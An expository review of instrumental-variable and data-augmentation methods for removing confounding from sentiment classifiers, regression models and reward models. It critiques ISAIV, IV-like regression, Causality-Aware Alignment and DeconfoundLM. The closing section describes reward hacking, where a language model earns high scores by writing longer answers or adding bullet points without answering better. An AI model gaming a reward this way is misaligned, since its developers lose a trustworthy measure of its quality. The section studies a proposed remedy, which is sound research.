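With 4, 8 and 16 edited copies per sentence, ISAIV's accuracy was 68.91, 69.66 and 65.54 percent on implicit restaurant cases, and 78.29, 76.00 and 75.43 percent on implicit laptop cases. With 16 copies, its overall accuracy on restaurants was 85.09 percent, the same as plain BERT's.

Wang and colleagues explain that using more copies makes the penalty more likely to detect misleading words, but also adds more sentences whose meaning has changed. This is probably right, but it conflicts with the derivation, in which an edit can only scale the meaning.

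The weight β also needed tuning, and the best value was 0.4 for laptops and 0.3 for CLIPEval. Wang and colleagues expected an intermediate value to work best, because a classifier that ignored opinion words altogether would misread explicit reviews. The table of copy numbers uses the same scores as the main results, and their description of the data lists only training and test sets. They may therefore have chosen these settings on the test data, which would make ISAIV look better than it is. The choice of copy number cannot explain the whole gain, since ISAIV with four copies still beat plain BERT on both sets of reviews.

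### Later methods

These scores are now dated, and ISAIV was not clearly the best method even in 2022. Li and colleagues had already reached 89.11 percent on restaurants and 82.76 percent on laptops by first training BERT on up to 1.56 million sentences from online reviews. Wang and colleagues' table omits that version and lists only a weaker one that did not start from BERT.

*Investigating the Role of Reasoning Augmentation in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Nguyen, Luu and Dang, 2026) lists newer results on the same test sets. The best method it lists, which trains an 11-billion-parameter language model, scored 82.02 percent on implicit restaurant cases and 88.00 percent on implicit laptop cases. GPT-4o, with no training on the reviews, scored 71.16 and 72.00 percent.

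*Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses front-door adjustment, which Wang and colleagues had ruled out. The observed intermediate step is the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The method samples 20 chains of reasoning for each review, groups similar ones, and weights the answers by group size.

With GPT-3.5, Ren and colleagues report an F1 score of 67.64 on implicit restaurant cases, compared with 54.33 for the best competing prompt. Their LLaMA-3 results are harder to interpret, because two of their tables give 71.63 and 90.17 for what appears to be the same test. The causal claim is also doubtful, because the hidden factor is the model's own bias, which probably shapes the reasoning directly. Front-door adjustment does not allow this.

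### The misleading words are inside the sentence

The edits are chosen independently of the words that the reviewer wrote, but they can change the misleading words in the sentence that the classifier reads. If deletion removes each word with a probability of 10 percent, "good" disappears from about one in ten copies of the review that praises the food and complains about the price. The causal diagram therefore needs an arrow from the instrument to the confounder, which breaks the independence condition. The draft lottery would have had the same problem if drawing a low number had also changed a man's education before he enlisted.

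The table below extends the earlier example, with s = 2, u = 1 and α values of 0.9 and 0.8. It shows how the penalty depends on how the edits change the words.

| What the edits do | Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale the real meaning, leave the misleading words alone | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Scale both | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Scale the real meaning, remove the misleading words from copy 2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
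| Remove the real meaning from copy 2, leave the misleading words alone | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.34 |

Wang and colleagues derive the first row, and the second follows from their own approximation. If an edited sentence really were α times the original, every part of it would shrink by α, including the misleading words, and the penalty would not push the classifier to ignore them. The derivation works only if the sentence shrinks while some of its words stay at full strength.

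Real edits are closer to the last two rows, because they usually remove a word completely or leave it alone. The penalty is then much larger than the derivation predicts and does not vanish when the α values are equal. It may well make the classifier rely less on "good" when the question is about the price, which may be why ISAIV does better on implicit cases. But it also discourages reliance on "good" when the question is about the food, because it penalises sensitivity to any word that an edit can remove, whether that word is misleading or carries the opinion.

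CiiV has a similar weakness. Its derivation assumes that the misleading patterns stay the same from one mask to the next, but Tang and colleagues defend the mask as an instrument by arguing that such patterns collapse when pixels disappear. They limit the method to these fragile patterns and exclude confounders that have a meaning of their own, such as a keyboard, which often appears beside a monitor and could confound a classifier that has to recognise monitors. Opinion words clearly have a meaning of their own, so ISAIV applies the penalty to a type of confounder that Tang and colleagues had excluded.

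### One multiplier for a whole sentence

The derivation also depends heavily on the linear step xᵢ ≈ αᵢx. This step is somewhat plausible for images, since a mask that shows more of an object usually makes it easier to recognise. Words do not work this way. Deleting "couldn't" from a review whose writer "couldn't justify" the price leaves almost all of the text in place but reverses the complaint. *Data Augmentation in a Hybrid Approach for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2021) suggests that random deletion would probably work badly on this kind of task, because removing a single word can easily change the sentiment.

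The version of BERT that Wang and colleagues used represents a sentence with 768 numbers, and a single multiplier scales them all without changing their proportions. The exact relation is M(xᵢ) = αᵢM(x) + rᵢ, where rᵢ is everything the multiplier misses. A best-fitting α exists however large rᵢ is, so fitting it does not test whether rᵢ is small. Any effect of rᵢ on the classifier's output goes into the penalty along with u, including the effect of a real change in meaning.

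This step also differs from a usual first stage, which predicts the treatment from the instrument. It predicts the edited sentence from the original one, which already contains the misleading words, so no part of its output is free of their influence.

### What higher accuracy can show about a causal effect

Annotators label reviews by reading them, so the reviewer's mood can affect the label only through the words. If the treatment is the complete sentence, it therefore has no hidden confounder in the ordinary sense, because anything that misleads the classifier is already in the sentence. The problem, as with the candidates' biographies, is which features of the text the classifier uses. The researcher wants it to use the words about one aspect and disregard the rest, and an instrument that changes all the words at random cannot separate these two groups.

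Even if the instrument were valid, better accuracy on reviews from the same source would be weak evidence that it had removed confounding. A confounded model predicts such reviews better than the true effect does, as in the four-row example, so removing confounding usually lowers accuracy. ISAIV instead raised accuracy, with a slight gain even on explicit cases. A regulariser that reduced overfitting without removing confounding would produce the same pattern, and overfitting is likely with only 2,313 training examples for laptops and 3,602 for restaurants.

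The implicit cases also include many sentences that express no opinion. Nguyen and colleagues quote one review that lists classic Italian dishes and another that says a laptop came without an installation disk. The correct label for both is neutral, though many readers would take the second as a complaint. A classifier that gave less weight to opinion words might label more of these sentences neutral and score higher without getting any better at inferring feelings.

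The original test sets are also poorly suited to the question because a classifier that relies on words about the wrong aspect will still usually be right. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) found in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* that all the aspects in a review have the same sentiment in 80 percent of the restaurant test cases and 84 percent of the laptop ones.

They therefore built a test that reverses the sentiment of every aspect except the one in question. "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" becomes "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", and the correct answer about the burgers is still positive. Accuracy on this test is much better evidence than ordinary accuracy, because the test changes the misleading words and keeps the answer fixed. Wang and colleagues ran a version from the TextFlint toolkit.

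| Percentage correct | Plain BERT | ISAIV |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, other aspects reversed | 57.04 | 58.77 |
| Laptops, other aspects reversed | 51.05 | 59.45 |

ISAIV did better on both, by more than eight points on laptops. But its accuracy was still 28 points lower than on the ordinary restaurant reviews and 21 points lower than on the ordinary laptop reviews, whereas a classifier that had stopped using words about other aspects would hardly be affected by the reversal. The comparison is rough, since the altered set contains only reviews that mention several aspects. It still suggests that ISAIV modestly reduced the classifier's reliance on misleading words but left most of it in place.

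Xing and colleagues tried the more direct remedy of adding altered reviews of the same kinds to the training data. They counted a case as correct only if the classifier got the original review and all its altered versions right. By this measure, BERT's score rose from 54.82 to 74.82 percent on restaurants and from 50.94 to 65.67 percent on laptops. The test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, which favours the method. The method also needs a record of which words express the opinion of each aspect, and Wang and colleagues had used an instrument to avoid making one. Some implied opinions have no such words. Xing and colleagues' program could not reverse "a 2-hour wait", because the complaint depends on knowing how long people expect to wait for a table.

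## What random edits can and cannot remove

ISAIV uses the classifier's output as the outcome, and that output changes with each edit. An annotator chose the label before the program altered the review, so the label stays the same. If a researcher instead uses the label as the outcome and the random edit as the instrument, the average label is the same whatever the edit, so the reduced form is zero. The edit does change the text, so the first stage is not zero, and the Wald ratio is always zero.

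An estimate of zero is correct when the edit changes only features that do not affect the label. Rotating a photograph of a cat does not change the animal it shows, so the true effect of rotation on the label is zero. But the estimate gives no information about features that the edit leaves alone, such as the shape of the ears. It also does not show whether the edit changed the correct label. If a program deletes "not" from a review, the true effect on the sentiment is large, but the estimate is still zero because the review keeps its original label.

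Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, worked out what such an instrument can still do. They add a fourth condition, outcome relevance, to relevance, independence and exclusion. It requires the instrument to carry information about the outcome. Textbooks rarely mention it because an instrument that changes the treatment is normally related to anything the treatment affects. A harmless edit fails this condition by design. Akbar and colleagues call a variable "IV-like" if it meets the first three conditions but may fail the fourth.

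Harmless edits meet independence and exclusion because they would not have changed the label. An annotator would have given a picture of a cat the same label if it had been rotated first. Randomly editing pictures after labelling is therefore equivalent to running an experiment that randomly edits them before labelling.

Harmless edits provide no instrument for the features that affect the outcome. In a linear model, they can move the inputs only in directions that have no effect on the outcome. If the treatment has any effect, there is at least one direction in which no harmless edit can move the inputs. The researcher is therefore always at least one instrument short, as with schooling and military service when there was only one instrument for both. Infinitely many functions then satisfy the instrumental equation, including the true one.

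### A loss that combines two kinds of error

To choose among these functions, Akbar and colleagues add the ordinary prediction loss to the instrument loss:

average of [Y − E(h(X) | Z)]² + α × average of [Y − h(X)]²

Here h is the function to be fitted, X is the edited input, Z is the edit, and α is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The first term, which is also Deep IV's loss, favours functions that agree with the instrument, and the second favours functions that predict well. This method is called IV-like regression.

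For one common kind of edit, the formula has a simple meaning. Suppose that the model is linear, all variables average zero, and the edit adds random noise of variance v to a single feature, whose weight in the model is w. The noise adds vw² to the first term, because only the edited feature varies with the edit. It also adds vw² to the prediction error in the second term. Adding the two terms and dividing by α gives

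prediction error on unedited inputs + v(1 + 1/α)w² + a constant

Ordinary regression on edited copies minimises the same expression without the 1/α. IV-like regression is therefore equivalent to ordinary regression with the variance of the editing noise multiplied by 1 + 1/α. Akbar and colleagues prove that their estimate has the smallest worst-case error over all edits up to a limit set by the same factor.

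### An example with two features

Suppose that Y is the star rating a customer gives a restaurant and X₁ is how warmly the review describes the service. The hidden factor U is the customer's mood, and N is the real quality of the service. X₂ is the number of exclamation marks, which here depends only on mood. Measure everything relative to its average, let N and U be independent with variance 1, and let

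X₁ = N + U

X₂ = U

Y = 2X₁ + U

The true weights are 2 for the description and 0 for the exclamation marks, since adding punctuation does not change what the customer thinks. Ordinary regression gives 2 and 1, because X₂ equals U, so 2X₁ + X₂ predicts Y perfectly.

Suppose a program adds random noise of variance v to X₂ and leaves Y unchanged. Regression on the edited data gives X₁ a weight of 2 + v/(1 + 2v) and X₂ a weight of 1/(1 + 2v). The last column of the table is the average squared difference between the fitted function and the true one, 2X₁, over unedited reviews.

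| Variance of the noise added to X₂ | Weight on X₁ (true value 2) | Weight on X₂ (true value 0) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Very large | 2.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

IV-like regression with noise of variance 1 and α = 1/3 gives the third row, since 1 + 1/α is 4.

Heavy editing halves the error and removes the false weight on exclamation marks, but it makes the weight on the description worse. The exclamation marks reflected the customer's mood, so including them in the regression adjusted for it. Once the program scrambles them, the description of the service is the only remaining sign of mood, so its weight includes part of the mood's effect. That weight becomes Cov(X₁, Y)/Var(X₁) = 5/2, the same as in a regression without X₂.

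The edit therefore helps someone who wants a function closer to the truth on average. But it gives a worse answer to a restaurant owner who wants to know how much improving the service would raise the rating, because ordinary regression already answered that question correctly.

### What the theorems guarantee

Akbar and colleagues prove two results for linear models with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, assuming the edits leave the true effect unchanged. Regression on edited copies never has a larger average error than ordinary regression, and IV-like regression never has a larger average error than regression on edited copies. The error is strictly smaller only if the edits change what they call spurious features.

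They state this last requirement in terms of how the features vary with the hidden factors, but their algebra depends on a slightly different condition, that the edits touch features to which ordinary regression gives the wrong weight. Suppose the restaurant data also included X₃, a noisy copy of the number of exclamation marks. X₃ is correlated with mood, but it adds no useful information beyond X₂, so ordinary regression already gives it the correct weight of zero, and editing it changes nothing.

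The guarantee covers the average error over inputs like those in the data. It does not cover individual weights, as the example shows, or even the total distance between the estimated and true weights, which Akbar and colleagues measure in two of their three experiments. If the description of the service were recorded in units four times as large, heavy editing would change its weight from 8 to 10 and raise the squared distance from 1 to 4.

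The result is still useful because a harmless edit at worst leaves the bias unchanged. Akbar and colleagues suggest that a researcher who does not know which features are spurious could try every harmless edit available. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, had proposed a more selective approach for data from several sources, such as different hospitals. They train a classifier to predict which source an example came from, and use it to measure how well each edit hides the features that reveal the source. This requires a record of each example's source, whereas Akbar and colleagues assume only inputs, outcomes and a list of harmless edits.

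### Three experiments

The first experiment was a simulation with 32 features and 2,048 examples. Akbar and colleagues built the edits from the true weights, which a real researcher would not know, so that the edits covered all 31 directions that do not affect the outcome. As hidden confounding grew, ordinary regression got worse. Regression on edited copies came closer to the truth, and IV-like regression came closer still. The ranking was similar when they discarded about a third of the directions at random.

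Two-stage least squares with the edits as instruments was unstable and generally poor. With 31 instruments for 32 treatments, it has no unique solution. In the restaurant example, minimizing the instrument loss alone sets the weight on exclamation marks to zero, but the loss is the same for any weight on the description, whether 2, 2.5 or a million. The ordinary loss rules out the absurd values.

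In theory, a very small α works best with unlimited data. In the simulation an intermediate value worked best, because a small α makes the method behave like the unstable one. IV-like regression also added little when the edits were very weak or very strong. The result for strong edits follows from the equivalence above, since multiplying the noise makes little difference when it is already large.

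The second experiment used a real device that Janzing and Schölkopf had built for earlier work. A laptop screen shows an image of three by three pixels, a webcam records it, and a light sensor in front of the screen produces a voltage. The hidden factor controls two small lamps, one that affects the webcam and one that affects the sensor. The experimenters recorded the lamps' setting, so Akbar and colleagues could adjust for it to estimate the true effect of the image, then hide the setting from the methods under test.

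They measured each method by

error / (error + error from assuming no effect)

An estimate equal to the true effect scores 0, and an estimate of no effect scores 0.5. The table gives averages over 12 data sets, with standard errors between 0.07 and 0.10 in the first three rows.

| Method | Rotations and flips | Shuffled pixels | Noise on pixels | All edits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
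| Regression on edited copies | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| IV-like regression | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Edited copies clearly reduced the bias. The results do not establish Akbar and colleagues' conclusion that IV-like regression reduces it further. IV-like regression was level with plain editing or slightly worse in three of the four columns, and its gain in the other, for noise on pixels, was not statistically significant by their own test. They tried three ways of choosing α, and the table shows the one that did best for three of the four sets of edits.

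Every average in the table is at least 0.5. The edits improved a badly misleading estimate, but on average the result was still about as far from the truth as assuming that the screen had no effect on the sensor. Plain editing scored worst with pixel noise, perhaps because this edit is not harmless, since a brighter or darker pixel changes the light that reaches the sensor.

The third experiment used coloured pictures of handwritten digits, and the task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier that used only the digit's shape could be right at most 75 percent of the time. In the training data, colour matched the label 80 or 90 percent of the time, so it predicted the label better than shape did. In the test data, colour matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

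The edits were small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. An ordinary classifier did badly on the test pictures, one trained on edited copies did much better, and IV-like regression with α chosen by cross-validation did best. Akbar and colleagues point out that the edits do not directly change the misleading feature, which of two colours a digit has. But changes to hue and saturation blur that feature, so the success fits the theory.

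It is less clear why cross-validation worked. Cross-validation chooses the α that predicts best on held-out data, which is confounded in the same way as the rest. In the restaurant example, it would favour the confounded weights 2 and 1, which predict every rating perfectly. Akbar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it affects most methods for predicting under changed conditions.

### Few edits to text are certainly harmless

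A researcher who edits text needs changes that preserve its meaning but alter the features that mislead the model. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, tested whether edits preserve meaning by having a language model compare each edited text with the original. Edits to layout, to conventions such as date formats, and to the spaces or quotation marks around a text always passed. Edits to words, such as typos, synonyms and dropped minor words, passed 74 percent of the time. The safest edits therefore leave the words alone, but the features that mislead a sentiment classifier are mostly words.

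Heavier edits are also more likely to change a prompt's meaning. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), people compared prompts containing typos with the originals. They judged that 88.3 percent kept their meaning and key information at the lowest rate of typos, and 63.3 percent at the highest. In the simulation by Akbar and colleagues, stronger edits gave better estimates, but only because the edits were harmless at any strength.

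Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. Deleting a small word from a question about the capital of France doesn't change the answer, but deleting "not" from a complaint may change its meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, split words, deletions of minor words and paraphrases to exam questions, and found that 99.8 percent of the judged cases kept the information needed for the answer. The edits still lowered the models' average accuracy by up to about 21 percent. Models evidently respond to features that do not affect the right answer, and for tasks like these, training on such edits is a fair use of the theorem.

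In sentiment analysis, random deletion removes words that matter as well as words that mislead. The table gives the average squared error in the restaurant example when the program adds noise of variance 1 to each edited feature. The first column of results uses the original equation, and the second uses Y = 2X₁ − U, as if customers in a good mood gave lower ratings.

| Edited features | Mood raises the rating | Mood lowers the rating |
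|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₂ only (harmless) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| X₁ only (changes the meaning) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both | 0.40 | 2.00 |

Editing both features gives the best result in one column and doubles the error in the other. Adding noise to X₁ pulls the weight on X₁ towards zero, which partly cancels the bias from mood when mood raises the rating and adds to it when mood lowers the rating. The researcher cannot observe mood, so they cannot tell which column applies.

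Edits can improve a model even when they sometimes make the label wrong. According to the survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), randomly swapping and deleting words improves models more than replacing words with synonyms or inserting new ones, even though swaps and deletions are more likely to make the label wrong. Replacing words with synonyms can also change the correct label. In *Can vectors read minds better than experts?* (2021), experts relabelled edited versions of children's answers to test questions. When the substitutes came from WordNet, a standard dictionary of related words, the label stayed the same in less than 83 percent of cases.

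Higher accuracy may also have nothing to do with confounding. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared ways of enlarging a training set, including the four random edits that ISAIV uses. Scores are macro F1, which counts rare and common classes equally. On film reviews with two labels, the edits raised the score only from 0.874 to 0.877. On comments with 28 emotion labels, some of them very rare, they raised it from 0.182 to 0.277, but a method that only repeated real sentences from the same class reached 0.292. Repetition randomises no words, so it cannot reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading words in the way the theory describes. On that task, the gain from random edits probably came mostly from extra training on the same sentences.

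*Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression* (2026) describes a method that changes the outcome along with the input. It fits a regression and assumes that the unexplained part of the outcome stays the same when some of the features change. The edited features must be unrelated to that unexplained part, so the researcher has to avoid features that a hidden confounder affects. In the restaurant example, the fitted weight on exclamation marks is 1, so adding one would wrongly raise the new rating by one star. Akbar and colleagues, by contrast, need edits that change the confounded features.

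The altered restaurant reviews in the previous section, which reverse the opinion of everything except the aspect in question, come closest to what the theorem requires. Making them depends on a record of which words describe which aspect, and random edits cannot replace that record.

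## A reward model as an instrument for a language model

*Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied the reasoning behind ISAIV to language models. Its method, Causality-Aware Alignment (CAA), uses a reward model as an instrument to make a language model's output less toxic and less slanted. The output improved, but probably not because the reward model worked as an instrument.

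Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far the model can change in one step. A penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the text fluent.

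### Training data and prompt as confounders

Xia and colleagues give the example of a model that continues the prompt "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone" with "being ignorant", although the prompt contains no insult. They blame the training text, where phrases such as "pretty sure" often appear near insults.

In the causal diagram, the language model is the treatment and its output is the outcome. The training data is one confounder, because it shapes the model and also influences the prompts people write. The other confounder is the prompt, which affects the output directly and also affects the model, because a language model can pick up patterns from examples in its prompt.

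They set two conditions for the reward model. It must not inherit biases from the training data or the prompt (independence), and it must affect the output only by changing the language model (exclusion). They do not list relevance, perhaps because tuning obviously changes the model.

### From instrument to training weight

CAA never computes an instrumental estimate. Xia and colleagues explain that traditional instrumental methods often assume linear relations, while language models are highly nonlinear. That is a weak reason, since Deep IV and its successors handle nonlinear relations. Xia and colleagues say they "slightly generalize" the use of an instrument and follow ISAIV's rationale. Under that rationale, if tuning changes the output while the training data and prompt stay fixed, the change is a causal signal, and if the output stays the same, the confounders dominate it.

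The procedure for each prompt has four steps.

1. The original model and the model in training each write a continuation.
2. The reward model scores both, giving r₀ for the original model and r for the model in training.
3. The weight is the absolute difference, w = |r₀ − r|, rescaled so that the smallest weight is 0 and the largest is 1.
4. Training multiplies the usual PPO loss for that example by the rescaled weight.

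The table shows what this does, with invented scores of 0.9 for a clean continuation and 0.1 for a toxic one.

| Original output | New output | Weight before rescaling | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Clean | 0.8 | Strongly encourages the new output |
| Clean | Toxic | 0.8 | Strongly discourages the new output |
| Clean | Clean | 0 | Almost none |
| Toxic | Toxic | 0 | Almost none |

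The last row does not fit the causal argument. By that argument, the confounders dominate when an output stays toxic, yet training almost ignores such outputs. Xia and colleagues describe the weights as a way to penalise small changes in reward, but multiplying a loss by nearly zero does not penalise anything.

Chance also affects the weights. The two models are identical when tuning begins, so if both choose their words with some randomness, their scores differ only by chance. The weight then measures how much the score varies between attempts. This may be why the method works, since it concentrates training on prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. One such prompt criticised cinemas for selling junk food. The original model continued it with a rant about liars and conspiracy theories, and the example received a weight of 2.95, apparently before rescaling. A prompt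 that called optimists foolish led to a mild continuation and received a weight of 0.06.

### How much CAA improved on PPO

Xia and colleagues used two small models, GPT-2 to continue texts and T5 to summarise news. The reward models were classifiers that other researchers had already trained on human labels. Xia and colleagues also scored the outputs with two other classifiers, trained on different data, to check that the language models had not merely learned to get good scores from one classifier. Lower scores in the table are better.

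| | Original model | PPO | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxicity of continuations* | | | |
| Training classifier | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| First separate classifier | 0.205 | 0.175 | 0.145 |
| Second separate classifier | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| *Bias in CNN/Daily Mail summaries* | | | |
| Training classifier | 0.444 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| First separate classifier | 0.357 | 0.306 | 0.287 |
| Second separate classifier | 0.282 | 0.227 | 0.222 |
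| *Bias in XSum summaries* | | | |
| Training classifier | 0.313 | 0.260 | 0.190 |
| First separate classifier | 0.214 | 0.178 | 0.161 |
| Second separate classifier | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.148 |

CAA did better than PPO on every line, and also in a test that asked for positive film reviews. CAA's improvement on toxicity did not make its text less fluent than PPO's. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected the words are and is lower for more fluent text, was 30.9 for CAA and 31.3 for PPO.

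The advantage is smaller when a separate classifier scores the outputs. CAA's toxicity is 41 percent below PPO's according to the training classifier, but 17 and 27 percent below according to the others. For the XSum summaries, the gaps are 27, 10 and 3 percent. The figures are averages of three runs with no measure of spread, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

The experiments also lack a comparison with PPO under some other weighting rule, such as one based only on how much a prompt's scores vary. Without it, the results show that weighting helps but not that the causal reasoning behind the weights is right.

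### Does the reward model qualify?

An instrument has to vary, but Xia and colleagues used one fixed reward model for each task, so the only possible comparison is between tuning with that reward model and not tuning at all. The first stage is then 1, because a prompt goes to the tuned model exactly when the developers send it there. The instrumental-variable estimate divides by the first stage, so here it is just the difference between the two models' outputs, as in an ordinary experiment.

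It is also unclear what confounding remains to be removed. Developers decide which model receives which prompt and can give both models the same one, so the prompt cannot distort the comparison. The training data affects the output through the model's weights, so if a model has learned to follow certainty with insults, those insults are part of its effect on the text, and a perfect estimate of that effect would include them. "Bias" here means objectionable content, whereas an instrument removes statistical bias, the error in an estimate.

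Independence is doubtful too, because reward models learn from human text and human judgements. Developers usually build them from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that when reward models were trained on different base models with identical preference data and settings, their scores still reflected the base model's biases. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested whether reward models score the same content equally in Standard American English and African American English. Eight models did not, while two showed no significant difference on average. The preferred dialect changed with the topic, so developers could not correct the scores by adding a constant. The human judgements are hard to inspect because little is known about who labels most reward datasets, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes.

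Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may not meet the conditions. A toxicity classifier trained on similar text might itself have learned to associate confident phrases with insults. Tuning against it would then discourage confidence as well as insults.

The exclusion restriction holds if the outcome is the text, since the reward model generates none of it. But CAA uses the score as its outcome, and the reward model produces that score. Replacing one classifier with another would change the score of an identical text, so the instrument directly affects the outcome.

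### People who write the prompts and judge the answers

Confounding is easier to identify in the data used to train reward models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that users often write a prompt and then choose between two answers to it. Medical experts ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and probably like jargon more than other people do. Expertise therefore affects both the text that users judge and their judgement. A reward model trained on these choices may learn that jargon suits specialised questions, and a worried patient who asks one would then get an answer written for doctors.

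Some differences between users do not cause this problem. The standard formula for preferences gives the probability that a user prefers the first answer as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A user who is generous to all answers adds the same amount to both rewards, which leaves r₁ − r₂ unchanged. Expertise does cause the problem, because it changes how much a user values one answer relative to the other.

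Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a public dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. Each labeller aimed to reward either helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers varied how often the prompt type matched the labeller's aim in training, then tested reward models on cases where the two did not match. When the two always matched in training, all three kinds of reward model were just under 55 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose as matches became less frequent. A version trained to keep the labeller's aim out of its internal summary of the text did best, especially when confounding was strong.

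The models in this test had access to each labeller's aim, which a company would rarely know about its users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices and recommend collecting data through deliberate interventions. Randomly assigning prompts would break the link between users' traits and the text they judge, but users would still have different preferences.

### DeconfoundLM and known confounders

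Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, showed how easily a model learns from a confounded score. On a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visited early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small language model to prefer higher-scoring answers. "Happy" appeared in 13.7 percent of the model's answers when it had only been trained to imitate the data, and in 21.2 percent after preference training. In training pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer scored higher only slightly more often than the other, 958 times against 887 (52 percent).

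Loghmani's second test used headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A model trained on the experiments ranked new pairs of headlines with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on only one headline from each experiment, as in an ordinary log, scored 0.74. Confounding may explain part of this gap, but the second model was also trained on far fewer headlines and had no direct comparisons between headlines for the same story.

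To correct the scores, Loghmani proposes DeconfoundLM, which assumes

observed score = effect of the text + effect of the known confounders + noise

The method estimates the second term, subtracts it, and trains the reward model on what is left. In one simulation, the score of a sports headline was its sentiment plus 0.1 times the popularity of the topic, and popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment. A cheerful headline therefore gained 1 directly and lost 1.05 through popularity, a net effect of −0.05, so the raw scores gave no sign that sentiment helped. The average sentiment of the generated headlines was:

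- 0.493 after training on the raw scores;
- 0.850 with DeconfoundLM;
- 0.881 after training on the true effect of sentiment plus noise.

DeconfoundLM uses an instrument only to estimate the effect of popularity, a recorded confounder. Popularity is the treatment in that step, and the text has no instrument. Loghmani does not name the instrument, but in the simulated equations the region of the team mentioned in the headline could serve as one, because it affects the score only through popularity.

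The corrected scores are reliable only if no hidden confounder remains, a demanding assumption that Loghmani makes. In holiday rentals, for example, listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings because they are cheap, so a model trained on bookings might use the word for a luxury house. If something unrecorded, such as a beautiful view, affects both price and bookings, estimating the effect of price requires an instrument. But the view probably affects the title as well, so its effect stays in the score even after the effect of price is accurately estimated and subtracted.

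Other corrections also require someone to name the confounder. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses no instrument, but adds a regulariser that penalises a reward model if its scores are distributed differently for, say, short and long answers. This can remove too much of the difference in scores, because if longer answers are better on average, they should score higher.

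### Users who choose their own model

Logs of everyday use are confounded in another way. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes short summaries, picks a model known for them, and rates the result highly. The difference between two models' average ratings therefore also reflects differences between their readers.

They combine a small experiment with the ability to rerun a model on stored prompts.

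1. Assign models to users at random and record the ratings. From these, learn how users on average rate a given output for a given prompt.
2. Run every model on the same stored prompts.
3. Predict the rating of each output and average the predictions for each model.

They proved that this recovers each model's true average rating even without the logs, which only make the estimate more precise. The proof assumes that a user's hidden traits affect the output only through the recorded prompt. This assumption fails in a long conversation where earlier answers shape later questions. The proof also assumes that the choice of model affects the rating only through the text. This exclusion condition fails if users can see a model's name and have opinions about it.

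To test how much the logs help, Jin and Syrgkanis simulated users' choices among 20 models that had summarised 48 news articles. They measured the quality lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, by following each method's recommendation instead of using the best model for each article. With 20 randomised ratings, the loss was 0.0170 for the experiment alone and 0.0128 for the best method that also used 2,000 log entries. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. In this simulation, a few hundred randomised ratings were therefore as useful as the logs.

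### Response templates against reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high scores without giving better answers, for instance by writing longer answers or adding bullet points. To address this, Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using randomly assigned response templates as an instrument. The templates fix an answer's format independently of its content. The effect of response quality on human preference would then be the Wald ratio, with the template as instrument and quality as treatment.

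The template seems to be a poor instrument for quality, because such an instrument should change an answer's quality without changing its appearance, and a template changes the appearance. Suppose that one unit of quality raises the rating by 1, and that a tidy template improves quality by 0.1 and adds another 0.3 to the rating by looking neat. The estimated effect of quality is then (0.1 + 0.3)/0.1 = 4, four times the true effect. The calculation also needs a measure of quality that the format does not influence, and if developers had one, they could train on it directly.

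Random templates would be more useful in a plain experiment. If two groups of raters see the same content in different formats, the difference between their ratings is the effect of format, and developers could subtract it from the scores.

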